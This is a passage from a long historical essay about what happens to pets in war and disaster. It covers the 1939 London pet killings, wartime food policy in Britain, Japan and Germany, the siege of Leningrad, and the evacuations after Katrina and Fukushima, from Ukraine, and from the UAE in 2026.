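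People may also have confused the pamphlet with a government handbook. The Home Office's air-raid department published *Air Raid Precautions for Animals* in 1939 as the twelfth handbook in its series, and the Imperial War Museums catalogue lists the department as the author. RCVS Knowledge mentions a Home Office publication with a prominent advertisement for a captive bolt pistol, which kills by driving a metal bolt into an animal's skull. The National Archives' *Cash captive bolt pistol for animal destruction* (1939) identifies such an image as coming from the handbook. The advertisement did not instruct owners to kill their pets, but a worried reader could easily have taken the pamphlet and the handbook for a single official policy.

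In its booklet *Wartime Aids for All Animal Owners*, NARPAC also told people that "those who are staying at home should not have their animals destroyed". It argued that animals were in no more danger than people, that it would see to the injured ones, and that cities needed cats and dogs to keep down rats and mice. Kean's 2019 article quotes this passage straight after describing the committee's creation in August 1939, which makes it look like a warning that owners ignored. But Atlas Obscura dates the booklet to the weeks after the killing, and RCVS Knowledge dates it later still, after Herbert Morrison became Minister of Home Security in October 1939 and asked for measures to stop the slaughter.

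Morrison did not take that office until October 1940, so RCVS Knowledge's date can't be right. The new measures also predate his appointment. The Manawatu Times' *Protecting Pets* (1939), in a report from London dated 14 October 1939, describes plans for volunteer "animal guards" on residential streets and about 300 first-aid posts for animals. The booklet discusses the growing use of horses under petrol rationing, which began on 23 September 1939, so it probably appeared that autumn, too late for the first week of the war. NARPAC may have said something similar earlier, but the best-dated warning from that week appeared in The Times on 7 September, when the mortuaries were already full.

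The warning in The Times excepted owners who were going away or being evacuated. The pamphlet and the booklet therefore contradict each other less than they seem to, since the pamphlet was mainly for people who were leaving and the booklet for those who were staying. An owner who read only the pamphlet's last line could miss the difference.

The pamphlet's influence is harder to establish. Owners had asked charities to kill their pets in 1938, before NARPAC existed, so they didn't need a pamphlet to give them the idea. Regional differences are also evidence against the pamphlet being the main cause. If Gower's 750,000 covered the whole country and the London figure is right, about 350,000 pets died outside London, or 6 to 9 per cent of those living there, compared with 20 to 26 per cent in the capital. Everyone had access to the same advice, but Londoners expected the worst of the bombing.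 London also had many charity clinics that would kill a pet cheaply, which could explain part of the gap.

Kean puts more weight on owners' decisions and official neglect. In a passage that Dickey quotes, she says the state was not directly responsible but that its "lack of action" made it easier for people to break with their animals. The contrast with the treatment of children supports her view. In the first days of September, the government moved about 1.5 million people out of the cities, most of them schoolchildren and mothers with infants. Parents could send a child away by train, but pet owners had to find a willing friend in the country or get one of the Duchess's few places. If the charities' proposal of April 1939 had been working on a large scale, many owners would have had somewhere other than the clinic to take a dog.

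The pamphlet probably did its harm by presenting the killing as kind. An owner who was leaving London and had found no home for the cat was told by an official committee of vets and animal charities that killing it was the considerate thing to do. That would have persuaded some undecided owners. RCVS Knowledge suggests that others saw it as a patriotic duty. No one recorded how many of the owners in the queues were about to leave home, the fact that would do most to settle the argument between Campbell and Kean.

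### Why owners did it

Most explanations start with the fear of bombing. Juliet Gardiner, in *Blood, Toil, Tears & Fido*, another review of Kean's book, writes that owners who had seen their pets terrified by fireworks on Bonfire Night dreaded what an air raid would do to them. Others feared that a frightened animal would bolt into the blacked-out streets and get lost or run over. Air-raid rules made this worse, since public shelters were not supposed to admit animals, and owners who used them would have to leave their dogs outside or at home.

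Owners also worried about food. Rationing did not begin until January 1940, but people expected it, and older Londoners remembered hungry strays and public hostility to pampered pets in the First World War. The Northern Advocate named evacuation and the call-up alongside rationing. A man who lived alone with a dog and had just received his call-up papers needed someone else to care for it, whether or not bombs fell. Such an owner could still love his dog but have no way to keep it, and a free boarding kennel would probably have saved it.

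Kean adds another motive, the need to feel useful, which depends less on any particular danger. People had spent months waiting for a catastrophe they could do nothing about, and in interviews before the war about half of those questioned on morale expressed a sense of helplessness. The declaration of war set off a burst of activity, in which people returned library books, shut up their houses and sent away their children. Kean, quoted by Wray, describes killing the cat as "one more thing people had to do". This motive fits the calm of the queues better than panic does, but it is hard to test because few owners would have admitted to a vet, or to themselves, that they were having a healthy dog killed to feel useful.

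Killing a pet was also more ordinary than it is now. Andrews notes that people routinely drowned unwanted kittens and puppies, and the RSPCA was already destroying thousands of animals each week before anyone expected an air raid. Owners in September 1939 were extending a familiar practice to healthy adult animals.

Two cases show how much owners' motives could differ. In the first, which Dickey takes from Kean's book, a man who was leaving London had his cat Lulu killed. He explained that he couldn't take Lulu with him and hated the idea of the cat living with strangers or facing the dangers of wartime. He would apparently have refused a good home if someone had offered one. In the second, a boy saw a handsome ginger cat in the queue outside a vet's and insisted that his mother rescue it. The owner, who had presumably joined the queue for lack of an alternative, let the cat go, and it lived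 with the boy's family through the Blitz.

Lulu's owner was, by his own account, acting out of love, and Time told its American readers that other Britons had also killed their pets "rather than see them die horribly in air raids". Such statements are good evidence of what people wanted to believe about themselves. Mercy is also the most respectable reason an owner can give for having a healthy animal killed. The Times attributed many of the deaths to mere inconvenience, and clearly thought some owners were using mercy as an excuse.

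Some adults reasoned about their children in the same way. In the summer before the war, a housewife told Mass-Observation, a project that collected diaries and interviews from the public, that she had secretly hoarded enough poison to kill herself, her husband and all the children. She did not intend to warn them. A 45-year-old father said he would "rather see my two boys dead" and would poison them if he thought it was coming. Dickey presents these as plans for life under German occupation, though the housewife said she did not want to live through another war.

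No wave of child killings followed. Dickey suggests that many people redirected the impulse and had their pets killed instead of their children. He compares the pets to the deer in the Greek myth of Iphigenia, which a goddess substitutes for the girl as her father is about to sacrifice her. He argues that a pet was close enough to a person to be an object of mercy but still expendable enough to kill.

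His comparison is partly right about the position of pets, but there is little evidence that people killed them as substitutes for their children. Evidence would include cases of parents who had thought of poisoning their children and then had the dog killed, and the Mass-Observation quotations contain none. If he were right, households with children should also have killed more pets than childless ones, but nobody collected the figures. A plainer explanation fits the same facts. People feared a terrible death for everyone they loved. Almost every parent recoiled from killing a child, which was murder, and the state offered to evacuate children to the countryside instead. Having a pet killed was lawful and cheap, and a committee of experts had called it kind.

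### How likely did disaster have to be?

The reasoning of an owner like Lulu's can be written as a calculation, assuming the owner cares only about the pet's welfare. If the pet lives out its days in peace, the rest of its life is worth *L*. A terrible end, such as burning or starving, is a loss of *S*, and a painless death now counts as zero. If the chance of the terrible end is *p*, keeping the pet has an expected value of (1 − *p*) × *L* − *p* × *S*. The owner has the pet killed if this value is negative, which happens when *p* is greater than *L* / (*L* + *S*).

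Suppose, using invented numbers, that *L* is 10 and *S* is 30, so the feared suffering is three times as bad as the remaining life is good. The threshold is then 10 / 40, or 25 per cent. An owner who puts the risk at 20 per cent keeps the dog, while one who puts it at 30 per cent takes it to the vet to be killed.

Suppose a second owner loves her dog twice as much. She counts its future happiness as 20 and its possible suffering as 60, so her threshold is 20 / 80, still 25 per cent. Greater affection raises both values in the same proportion, so the decision depends on how likely she thinks the suffering is. Real owners also weigh their own grief at losing the pet against the trouble and expense of keeping it. Affection can distort the estimates too. Someone who lies awake picturing the dog in a burning house may rate *S* at 90 instead of 30, and then a risk of just over 10 per cent is enough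 to favour killing it.

In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British military planning, worked with an estimate that Germany would bomb Britain for 60 days, killing 600,000 people and injuring 1.2 million. Planners had based the expected casualties per ton of bombs largely on a few First World War raids. Pet owners did not see these planning papers, but they had seen newsreels of bombed Spanish towns and had gas masks at home.

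Yet even that forecast would not have justified killing a pet in the illustration above. Greater London had about 8.6 million people. If all 1.8 million casualties had occurred there, and pets had faced the same risk as people, *p* would have been 21 per cent, just under the threshold. An owner who rated the suffering at 40 instead of 30 would have had a threshold of 20 per cent and killed the pet. Fear of hunger or gas on top of the bombs could have had the same effect. Small differences in what owners imagined were enough to determine whether they killed a pet, and nobody had good grounds for choosing one number over another.

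No bombs fell on London that autumn, and sustained bombing began a year later. Over the whole war, bombing killed about a tenth as many British civilians as planners had expected in two months. It killed roughly 30,000 people in London and seriously injured some 50,000, together just under 1 per cent of the city's pre-war population. At that rate, bombs would have killed or badly hurt fewer than 4,000 of the 400,000 pets. The risk was higher for those who stayed throughout, since many people had left, and cats and dogs may have fared differently from people. The RSPCA thought their small size might help them survive. Still, no plausible correction brings the figure near a quarter. Hunger was also a smaller danger than owners had feared, because most of them kept finding food for their animals.

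The calculation is different for people who were leaving and had nobody to take the pet. A cat shut in an empty house, or a dog loose in the streets, was likely to come to a bad end even without a war. If the owner had tried everything, the pamphlet's advice was defensible. But for these animals, *p* depended mainly on whether anyone offered them a home, and much less on German bombing. The government and the charities could have influenced how many animals were offered homes.

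For owners who were staying, the formula leaves out a third choice, which was to wait. They could keep a dog and still have it put down the next week if the news got worse. Killing it at once made sense only if they expected to have no chance later. Many did expect that, because they thought the war would open with a massive air attack, after which there might be no vet to go to. This belief about timing mattered as much as the belief about casualties, and it was just as wrong. The diarist Nella Last, in Barrow-in-Furness, wondered at first whether to have her dog put down, but she kept him and later wrote that he lay with his head on her foot when she was sad. London's owners would have had a year to change their minds, and some reportedly went to the vet when the bombing began in September 1940.

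## Pets as luxuries: food shortage and state orders in wartime

The owners who queued to have their pets killed in September 1939 feared things that had not happened yet. In a long war, food does run short. Owners may be as fond of their pets as ever, but neighbours begin to resent the food they eat, and officials start to consider their meat ration or the use of their skins.

### Britain in the First World War

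Pets in Britain drew resentment between 1914 and 1918. In 1915 The Times said that, with every penny needed for the Empire, this was no time "to maunder over cats". The next year it printed pictures of cats on silk pillows at the Lambeth Cat Show and remarked that several were fat. Dickey thinks the remark stung because many people were going hungry, and that much of the public, especially the middle and lower classes, saw pets as competing with people for food. Cat lovers defended their pets by pointing out that they caught mice.

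Dogs had a harder time. Philip Howell, in *The Dog Fancy at War* (2013), describes an "agitation against dogs" in which critics accused breeders and exhibitors of frivolity and of wasting food. The breeders tried to save their own animals by making the same accusations against mongrels, strays and "useless" people. An Irish wolfhound breeder quoted in National Purebred Dog Day's *The Fancy during the Great War* remembered that the Kennel Club registered only litters bred with its special permission, which it rarely gave because of the food situation. The authorities restricted the ingredients of dog biscuits but never rationed the biscuits. Some campaigners wanted to ban dogs from towns and have most of them put down. According to Your Dog's *Remember the four-legged heroes*, the National Canine Defence League fought the proposal, and it did not become law.

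Public hostility depended a good deal on whose animal it was. Andrews notes that people tolerated sheepdogs because they worked, and that charities fed the dogs of men at the front because the dog by the fire stood for the home the men were fighting for. Rich women's lapdogs drew more hostility because neither reason applied to them.

Nobody counted how many pets died or changed hands because of the food shortages and state orders. Battersea Dogs' Home took in more and more supposed strays, but some were brought in by owners who could no longer feed them. These owners slipped off the dog's collar, led it in on a piece of string and claimed to have found it. One woman broke down when her dog tried to follow her out.

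### Why Britain went on feeding its pets after 1939

During the Second World War, British ministries estimated that dogs consumed 280,000 tons of food a year and cats 18 million gallons of milk, although giving milk to cats was against the rules. For a population of some 47 million, that was about 16 grams of food a day and three pints of milk a year per person. The figures were uncertain because dogs had lived largely on scraps before the war and nobody had a count of the country's cats.

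The government decided against banning the manufacture of pet food because it expected owners to feed their animals from their own plates instead. Suppose, with invented figures, that people could have eaten 40 of every 100 tons of dog food. A ban would free those 40 tons, but if owners then gave their dogs 70 tons from the kitchen, people would have 30 tons less than before. The fonder owners were of their pets, the less food a ban would save. Owners could do this to some extent because many foods were not rationed and anyone with money could buy them. Housewives, in turn, made soup from bones meant for the dog.

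Officials also considered raising the dog licence fee of seven shillings and sixpence or controlling breeding, according to papers cited in Howell and Kean's article on wartime emotions, *The dogs that didn't bark in the Blitz*. Early in 1942 a civil servant warned that the public would be "extremely sensitive" about any drastic step. In August an official named Broadley rejected the proposals, writing that "the steps we take cannot always be logical" and that psychological factors counted. He doubted that having fewer dogs would help the war effort. According to Kean, civil servants also refused to copy Germany, which was conscripting dogs for war work.

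These officials worried about morale, meaning owners' willingness to keep working and endure the bombing. Owners could not vote the government out, because Parliament had postponed general elections for the duration of the war, but the government needed their cooperation every day. Mass-Observation surveyed opinion on dogs in the summer of 1941. In London, 63 per cent of those it asked reported no difficulty in keeping a dog. Half the women said the dog mattered more to them than before, and none said it mattered less. The researchers found that most people had no strong feeling that keeping a dog was unpatriotic.

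Some people disagreed. One man of about 30 wanted pets "looked after by the government or destroyed". A younger man, whose dog had recently died, said people had been downright rude to him about it. Mass-Observation thought men and better-off people would be more willing to sacrifice a dog if food ran very short.

Howell and Kean use these surveys to argue that the story of the 1939 massacre has hidden a much longer record of devotion. They are probably right about most owners, but the surveys are a weak measure of how many animals survived.

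In 1945 Mass-Observation judged that fairly few owners had got rid of a dog because of wartime difficulties and not yet replaced it. That count excludes a family that had its dog killed in 1939 and bought another in 1941. Some of this research may have had a client who wanted people to keep dogs. The 1941 report advised on what to stress in "dog propaganda", and the archive files a March 1945 survey under the name of Bob Martin, a maker of dog medicines.

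The National Air Raid Precautions Animals Committee gave out free identity discs, which the BBC praised on air. Before the war was half over, the committee had registered more than three and a half million animals. It estimated that the country had six to seven million cats and dogs. If that estimate was right and the registered animals were all cats and dogs, at least half of the country's cats and dogs wore the committee's blue and white disc.

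British officials tolerated pets during the war, but this did not guarantee the animals food. *Dogs Face Famine*, a wartime newspaper report from London, described pets going hungry in many areas because horsemeat, their only official ration, had run out. It also described owners queuing at the City markets, where dealers still had some. Officials also did not tolerate every animal that people were fond of. Stray dogs attached themselves to British soldiers retreating to Dunkirk in 1940, and many of the men expected to bring them home. Some succeeded, but the military shot other dogs before leaving, and RSPCA inspectors killed a significant number of those that reached quarantine in England.

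### Dogs and cats for fur in Japan

In February 1940 a member of Japan's parliament, Kita Reikichi, proposed killing every dog and cat in the country except army dogs. He argued that this would provide skins and save feed, and that Germany had done the same in the First World War. The army minister, Hata Shunroku, avoided the question, saying it needed more study whether it was right to take away dog lovers' pleasure.

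Within four years officials were doing much of what Kita wanted. In *アジア太平洋戦争下 犬、猫の毛皮供出献納運動の経緯と実態*, the historian Nishida Hideko reconstructs the authorities' campaign to collect dog and cat fur. It began with a shortage of rabbits, whose fur the armed forces used to line winter and flying clothes. The government of Hokkaido, the northern island, had planned for 120,000 farms to raise 24 rabbits each, or 2.88 million a year, but even in the best year, 1939, the island produced fewer than 500,000. As food ran short, families ate the rabbits themselves.

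Hokkaido began collecting dogs in 1943 and added cats in 1944, at the navy's request. That autumn the ministries of munitions and health instructed governors throughout Japan to collect dogs, for their hides and to control rabies. Neighbourhood associations, which already handled rationing, went from house to house counting pets, and the Hokkaido government used the counts to set a quota for each town. British officials had also registered millions of pets, but to identify lost animals.

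Local officials used whatever arguments they could find to persuade people to give up their dogs. In Nakano, in Tokyo, they cited the food shortage and appealed to people to do it for the sake of humanity. In Hachioji, they called for a "special attack corps" of dogs, borrowing the name of the units that flew suicide missions.

Many owners resisted as far as they dared. A newspaper in Tottori, in western Japan, reported in June 1945 that some had begged officials to spare a dog they had raised as family, and that one had said life would not be worth living without it. Others, who tended to be influential, argued back. The paper held up as a better example a former city councillor who handed in a bitch with her newborn puppies, along with the tanned skin of the bitch's parent. Nishida's chapter on the results, *犬、猫の毛皮供出献納運動の実施と結果*, reprints the article and treats it as propaganda, which makes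 the paper's admission that people pleaded for their dogs more believable.

Nishida also interviewed a man who had helped with the killing in Hokkaido when he was 15. People queued with their animals, a clerk paid them a yen or half a yen for each, and the team killed the animals with a hammer in front of their owners. One of his friends was too frightened to go on and went home. The man still dreamed about the killing more than sixty years later, and he had never told his family. Another witness, who was ten at the time, remembered his father explaining that a farm could keep one cat to catch mice.

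The figures for Hokkaido are better than those for London in 1939 because the skins were counted. The company that processed them recorded 15,000 dogs and 45,000 cats for the financial year 1944, against quotas of 29,664 and about 77,000. Officials had a house-to-house count to work from, but they got only a little over half of what they had demanded. The 1944 totals are suspiciously round and come from a company history published in 1960. Nishida gives 30,157 dogs for the whole campaign, but 5,200 of these date from the year beginning in April 1946, after Japan had surrendered, so the wartime total was at most about 25,000.

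According to a veterinary association's history, vets in Kanagawa, south of Tokyo, poisoned 17,000 dogs in two months of 1944. Owners there received about 375 grams of beef or pork for each dog. In Tottori, owners had given up 656 of the prefecture's 1,800 dogs by mid-June 1945. The 1,800 included strays, so the share of pets taken was probably higher than 36 per cent. Figures from three regions, one of which took cats as well as dogs, cannot give a reliable national total.

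Tens of thousands of families had lost a pet for its fur, but soldiers may not have gained much. In a chapter on surviving army coats and boots, Nishida notes that no clear record or testimony shows whether the pets' fur went into them. When the war ended, the army's clothing depot in Sapporo still held 65,276 rabbit skins, more than all the dog and cat skins collected in Hokkaido in 1944. The depot supplied garrisons on distant islands that ships may have been unable to reach, so the leftover skins don't prove that the shortage was invented.

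Officials in Tottori exempted army dogs, registered hunting dogs and the Japanese breeds protected as natural monuments, but not ordinary mongrels. The Japan Times' *Japan the history behind its love affair with dogs* (2012), a review of Aaron Skabelund's book Empire of Dogs, describes how the Japanese breeds had gone from targets of extermination to symbols of the nation.

### Whose pets?

In wartime Germany, the right to keep a pet could depend on who the owner was. Letters from Omi (2021), a family-history blog that cites a reference work, dates the order forbidding Jews to keep pets to 15 February 1942. The blogger's father, who as a boy had wanted to be a vet, was still upset by the decree as an adult.

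Victor Klemperer, a scholar of Romance languages in Dresden, recorded the ban in his diary only in May. He was a Protestant convert with Jewish parents, and the state had already taken his professorship. He also lost his car and his house, according to VQR, an American literary magazine. His diary says the ban covered dogs, cats and birds, applied to anyone who lived with a Jew required to wear the yellow star, and did not allow owners to give the animals to someone else. Klemperer and his wife Eva, who was not Jewish, had kept their tomcat Muschel for more than eleven years. They had a vet kill him to spare him the official collection.

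The three months between the two dates may only mean that the order took time to reach Dresden. There seems to be no count of the animals. The ban can't have saved much food, since most of Germany's Jews had already fled or been deported. A government that wanted only the food would have let non-Jewish neighbours take the pets or banned theirs too. Muschel died because he belonged to a Jewish household. The Klemperers still loved him, and they used the little choice they had left to make his death easier.

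The United States took a similar but milder approach when it sent Japanese Americans to camps in 1942. Mas Hashimoto recalls in 50 Objects' *Amache Dog Carving* that his family in California had to leave their white puppy, Sunny, behind because the authorities allowed no pets. Some families later had a pet brought in, and strays multiplied in the camps. When the camps closed, people again had to leave animals behind. According to 50 Objects, a government photographer reported that many were put down as a humane measure.

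A duty owed to an owner protects a pet only as far as the state respects the owner. British officials left dogs alone because they needed the goodwill of their owners. The German government wanted nothing from the Klemperers that it could have gained by being kind to their cat. This indirect protection can fail even when the owner has done nothing wrong and still loves the animal.

Comparing Britain with Japan is a weaker test of this idea than the German case, because Japan in 1944 was much closer to defeat and far shorter of supplies than Britain in 1942. A British government in the same position might also have requisitioned dogs. In Germany, Jewish and non-Jewish households lived in the same cities during the same war, but only Jewish households lost the right to keep cats.

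### Leningrad

In Britain, owners could usually keep a pet alive by going without a little themselves, but this became almost impossible in Leningrad after German forces cut the last land route into the city in September 1941. From late November until Christmas, office workers, children and other dependants received 125 grams of bread a day, bulked out with flour substitutes and containing at most 300 calories. A cat needs around 200 calories a day and a ten-kilogram dog about 600, so feeding the dog properly would have taken two people's entire bread rations.

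People ate cats and dogs, including their own, and by the spring of 1942 very few were left. No one knows how many there had been. A few families kept a cat alive through the siege, and survivors told these stories for decades because they were so unusual. Most owners had to choose between the pet and a child or parent who was already starving. Owners who killed their pets did not necessarily love them less than the Londoners who kept their dogs and fed them horsemeat and scraps.

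During the siege of Leningrad, hunger killed hundreds of thousands of people and emptied the city of pets, but only a small minority of residents ate human flesh. By the end of 1942 the police had arrested about 2,000 people for cannibalism, in a city that had some two and a half million residents when the siege began. The true number of cases was surely higher, and many of those arrested had cut flesh from people already dead. Revulsion probably did more than the law to restrain everyone else. Hume expected people in a starving city to stop respecting property, and some in Leningrad did steal bread and ration cards, but the ban on cannibalism held much better.

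## Pets left behind when people flee

Owners in besieged Leningrad were trapped with pets they could not feed. People fleeing a storm or a war may have plenty of pet food but only be able to get a seat on a bus that doesn't take animals. They love their pets as much as before, but an owner who won't leave a pet behind has to stay in danger.

A ban on animals can therefore make keeping a pet much harder. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an owner will accept up to 5 units of hardship to keep her cat. If the bus admits pets, she only has to hold the cat on her lap, a hardship of 1, and both of them leave. If the driver takes only people, keeping the cat means staying through the flood, a hardship of 8, so she leaves without it. The flood and her affection are the same in both cases. Her neighbour, who would accept 9 units for his dog, stays behind with it, so the ban endangers him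 as well as her cat.

### Hurricane Katrina

The mayor of New Orleans ordered everyone to leave on 28 August 2005, the day before Hurricane Katrina flooded most of the city. People with cars could take their pets if they had somewhere to go, but those who depended on public rescue usually could not. Boat, helicopter and bus crews commonly refused pets, though some relented, and Red Cross shelters admitted only service animals such as guide dogs. The Associated Press reported that a police officer took a dog from a small boy at the Superdome, the stadium where thousands had sheltered, and that the boy cried "Snowball" until he vomited.

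Rescue groups collected about 15,000 animals and returned perhaps a fifth or fewer to their owners. Estimates of the number of pets killed or stranded run as high as 600,000. Greater New Orleans had about half a million households, which at the usual American rate of pet ownership would have kept some 650,000 cats and dogs. The highest estimate can be right only if it covers much of the Gulf coast, or if almost nobody took their pets when they left.

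The best-known evidence on people who stayed comes from a survey published in 2006 by the Fritz Institute, a disaster-relief non-profit. Of those who had not evacuated, 44 per cent said they stayed at least partly because they did not want to leave their pets. Most people in the area did leave before the storm, so the figure does not mean that pets kept nearly half the city at home, as campaigners often imply. If a fifth stayed, 44 per cent of them would be about 9 per cent of everyone, and many of those had other reasons too.

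In another survey, the Washington Post, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University interviewed 680 adults in Houston's emergency shelters that September. About a third of those who had not left before the storm said the main reason was that they had no car or other transport. The survey probably understates the importance of pets, because owners who refused to leave a dog behind were unlikely to end up in a shelter for people.

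After a 1997 flood in Yuba County, California, Sebastian Heath and colleagues found that about a fifth of households with pets did not evacuate, compared with about a sixth of those without. The difference is modest, and a slow river flood gives people more time to leave than a hurricane does. But most of the people who returned to the closed area early went back to fetch an animal.

Congress responded to Katrina with the Pets Evacuation and Transportation Standards (PETS) Act of 2006, which the House of Representatives passed by 349 votes to 24. Tom Lantos, the congressman who introduced it, traced the bill to watching a boy lose his dog. The Act requires FEMA, the federal emergency agency, to ensure that state and local emergency plans take account of people with household pets and service animals. It also lets FEMA help pay for animal shelters and rescue. New Orleans now accepts pets on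 the buses it provides for residents who have no other way out.

The Act does not require hotels or every emergency shelter to admit animals, although many Americans believe it does. FEMA's definition of a household pet includes dogs, cats, rabbits and turtles, but not snakes, fish or horses. The duty concerns animals, but the Act frames it around the needs of "individuals with household pets", much as a contractarian would. Its supporters could argue that it would save human lives, which probably helped it more in Congress than an appeal on behalf of the animals would have.

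### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami crippled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in north-eastern Japan. By the following evening the government had told everyone within 20 kilometres, about 78,000 people, to leave. Many expected to be home in a few days. Buses and evacuation centres often would not take animals, so people left dogs chained up or shut indoors with some food.

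On 22 April the government closed the zone by law, and anyone who entered without permission risked a fine or detention. In May it began letting residents back for visits of a few hours. They could take out only what fitted in a plastic bag and had to leave pets for official teams to collect. By then, owners who had expected in March to leave their dogs alone for a weekend had been away for two months.

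Japanese owners must register their dogs, so the starting figure is better than the one for New Orleans. About 5,800 registered dogs lived in the zone before the disaster. The authorities estimated that about 2,500 dogs died in Fukushima prefecture, but that number covers a much larger area and includes dogs that drowned in the tsunami. There was no register of cats. Official teams eventually brought out roughly a thousand cats and dogs, and volunteers rescued others, sometimes illegally.

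Some people refused to leave or went back. Naoto Matsumura, a farmer from Tomioka, fled with his parents, but a relative turned them away for fear of contamination. He returned to feed his own animals, found his neighbours' dogs and cats starving, and stayed for years without running water. Sakae Kato also remained in the zone to look after cats that other people had left, and had 41 when Reuters visited him ten years later. Both men accepted a risk of cancer that they could not measure, largely to care for other people's animals.

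In 2013 Japan's environment ministry issued guidelines telling owners to take their pets with them when they evacuate, but the guidelines do not guarantee that owners and pets can stay in the same room at an evacuation centre. After the Kumamoto earthquakes of 2016, many owners slept in their cars with their animals because centres did not allow pets inside. This put them at risk of dangerous blood clots, which can form when people sit in cramped positions for several nights.

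### Ukraine

Ukrainians who fled the Russian invasion of February 2022 would normally have had to leave most of their pets at the border. Because rabies is much more common in Ukraine than in most of the European Union, EU rules ordinarily required a dog or cat from Ukraine to be microchipped and vaccinated against rabies, have a blood test at least 30 days later, and then wait another three months. For an unvaccinated pet, this would have taken about four months.

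The same regulation lets member states make exceptions when people have to leave in a hurry. The European Commission encouraged governments to do so, and Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Hungary admitted pets without the full paperwork. Vets chipped and vaccinated animals at the border or after arrival, and some countries required owners to isolate them at home. Ukraine's railway let passengers bring pets on evacuation trains. Britain still required quarantine but covered the cost. Officials found that they could manage most of the disease risk after the animals had crossed.

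There seems to be no EU-wide count of the pets that refugees brought from Ukraine. News photographs of refugees with cats inside their coats show that many people brought pets, but not what share of owners did. One woman carried her elderly German shepherd on her shoulders for part of the last 17 kilometres to Poland, because the dog kept falling. Other people stayed in Ukraine with animals they couldn't move. In March 2022, gunfire near Kyiv killed Anastasiia Yalanska, a 26-year-old volunteer, while she was delivering food to a dog shelter.

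The Ukrainian government barred most men aged 18 to 60 from going abroad, so many families that fled left behind a husband or father who could feed their pets. Animals in institutions had no such caretaker. At a municipal shelter in Borodianka, north-west of Kyiv, 222 of 485 dogs died after weeks locked in their cages without food or water during the Russian occupation. Some governments restored their normal entry rules for pets once people leaving Ukraine had more time to prepare.

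### The Gulf in March 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where most residents are foreigners, many looked for a way to leave. Airlines had stopped flying, and OSAC (2026), a US government security service, reported congestion at the land borders. Within days, newspapers in several countries reported dogs tied to lampposts in Dubai. Foreigners moving home had been leaving pets behind there long before the war, according to Dawn's *People fleeing war in the UAE are reportedly abandoning their pets* (2026).

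The obstacles differed by route. Emirates, the Dubai airline, flew Greeks home on special flights but took no animals in the cabin or the hold, according to The National's *'No family left behind'* (2026). Britain does not allow pets to arrive in the cabin on any flight, and Khaleej Times' *Pet relocation from UAE* (2026) says they normally travel as cargo. Pets bound for Britain also need a rabies vaccination, and those getting their first must wait three weeks after the injection. The EU has a similar wait and requires a health certificate issued no more than ten days before entry. If the airline cancelled the flight, as often happened that month, the certificate could expire and the owner would have to start again. Drivers heading for Oman needed an import permit and a rabies antibody test for their pets, though during the war Oman let pets cross before the test result came back.

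The three-week wait after a rabies vaccination probably stopped fewer owners than the coverage suggested. UAE law already requires owners to chip dogs and cats and vaccinate them against rabies, according to *Και με τα κατοικίδια, τι γίνεται;* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper To Vima. Pets with up-to-date vaccinations did not have to start the wait again. An owner who first had a pet vaccinated on 1 March could not take it into the EU before 22 March. For owners with their papers in order, the difficulty was finding a plane with space.

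#### Thousands, hundreds or 27

Kinship's *Thousands of Pets Abandoned as Expats Rush to Flee Dubai* supports its headline with statements from rescuers, who describe full shelters and constant calls. It repeats a statement to The Guardian by K9 Friends, a Dubai dog charity, that people were leaving suddenly and that it was caring for animals left at its shelter. These statements are first-hand evidence of abandonment, but they are not a count of abandoned pets.

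Aditi Gouri, who owns a boarding kennel in Dubai, gave a smaller figure. She told the Telegraph that volunteers had told her of "hundreds more abandoned pets than usual", according to indy100's *UAE organisations urge people to stop abandoning pets when leaving Dubai*. The closest thing to a count comes from one volunteer, who had seen about 200 posts in WhatsApp and Facebook groups about dogs left in the street, according to hirado.hu's *Házi kedvencek tömegeit hagyják magukra a Dubajból menekülők* (2026), a Hungarian report based on British newspapers.

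People may post about the same dog several times, and not every dog in the street has been abandoned. A Dubai radio presenter took in a wandering dog and used its story to urge owners not to leave their pets. Malay Mail's *Volunteers and animal shelters rescue abandoned pets as owners flee missile-targeted Dubai* (2026) reports that the dog turned out to have an owner and to be good at opening doors. But the posts would not have included any cat that nobody had yet found in an empty flat.

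In *'They're being left to die'*, Draper's report for the British radio station LBC, Anso Stander, who runs the Six Hounds sanctuary in Al Ain, said she had received 27 messages in one day asking her to take animals. Some owners warned that they would leave the animal if she refused. She also described a saluki tied so tightly to a lamppost that its collar had torn its throat. Someone had reported the dog to her, and she was still looking for it. Elsewhere, the article mentions the injury without saying that Stander was relying on someone else's report.

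Many of the reports rely on the same few people. Qazinform's *Dumped in Dubai* (2026) repeats Stander's 27 messages and quotes Claire Hopkins, a British volunteer who also appears in Draper's report and in Kinship's. The local press was more restrained. Khaleej Times' *Pet owners relocating from UAE face tough choices amid regional tensions* (2026) reported "a number of requests" and pets left behind "in some cases". UAE newspapers work under strict press laws, so their caution doesn't show that the problem was small.

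No official count of abandoned pets seems to exist. Dubai's municipality published figures of 227 pet adoption requests and 2,447 newly registered animals for April to June (خليل, 2026, *227 طلباً لتبنّي حيوانات أليفة خلال 3 أشهر في دبي*), but neither number measures abandonment. It is reasonable to conclude that abandonment rose in March, probably by hundreds of animals or more, and that nobody can support a claim of "thousands".

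Vets also received requests to kill healthy pets, as vets in London had in 1939. Hopkins said that most vets would refer the owner to a rescue group, and rescuers quoted by Qazinform agreed that most vets refused. hirado.hu relays a claim that some vets had killed healthy pets, and a Greek resident told To Vima that many owners were being forced to have their pets killed. None of these accounts includes the number of animals that died.

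Online critics were also quick to call any separation abandonment. They attacked a French influencer who flew to Mauritius and, because of the paperwork, left her dog in Dubai with its carer. If the carer kept looking after the dog, the influencer had not abandoned it in the sense used here, and it may have been better off than in a cargo hold.

#### Owners who would not leave

About 60 Greeks in Dubai refused repatriation because their government would not help bring their pets. To Vima reports that the foreign minister arranged a special flight after a public outcry. Danai Koukoulommati, one of the campaign's leaders, had already tried to board an Emirates flight with her husband and cats but could not get on. On 18 March an Aegean Airlines plane took 101 people and 45 pets from Abu Dhabi to Athens.

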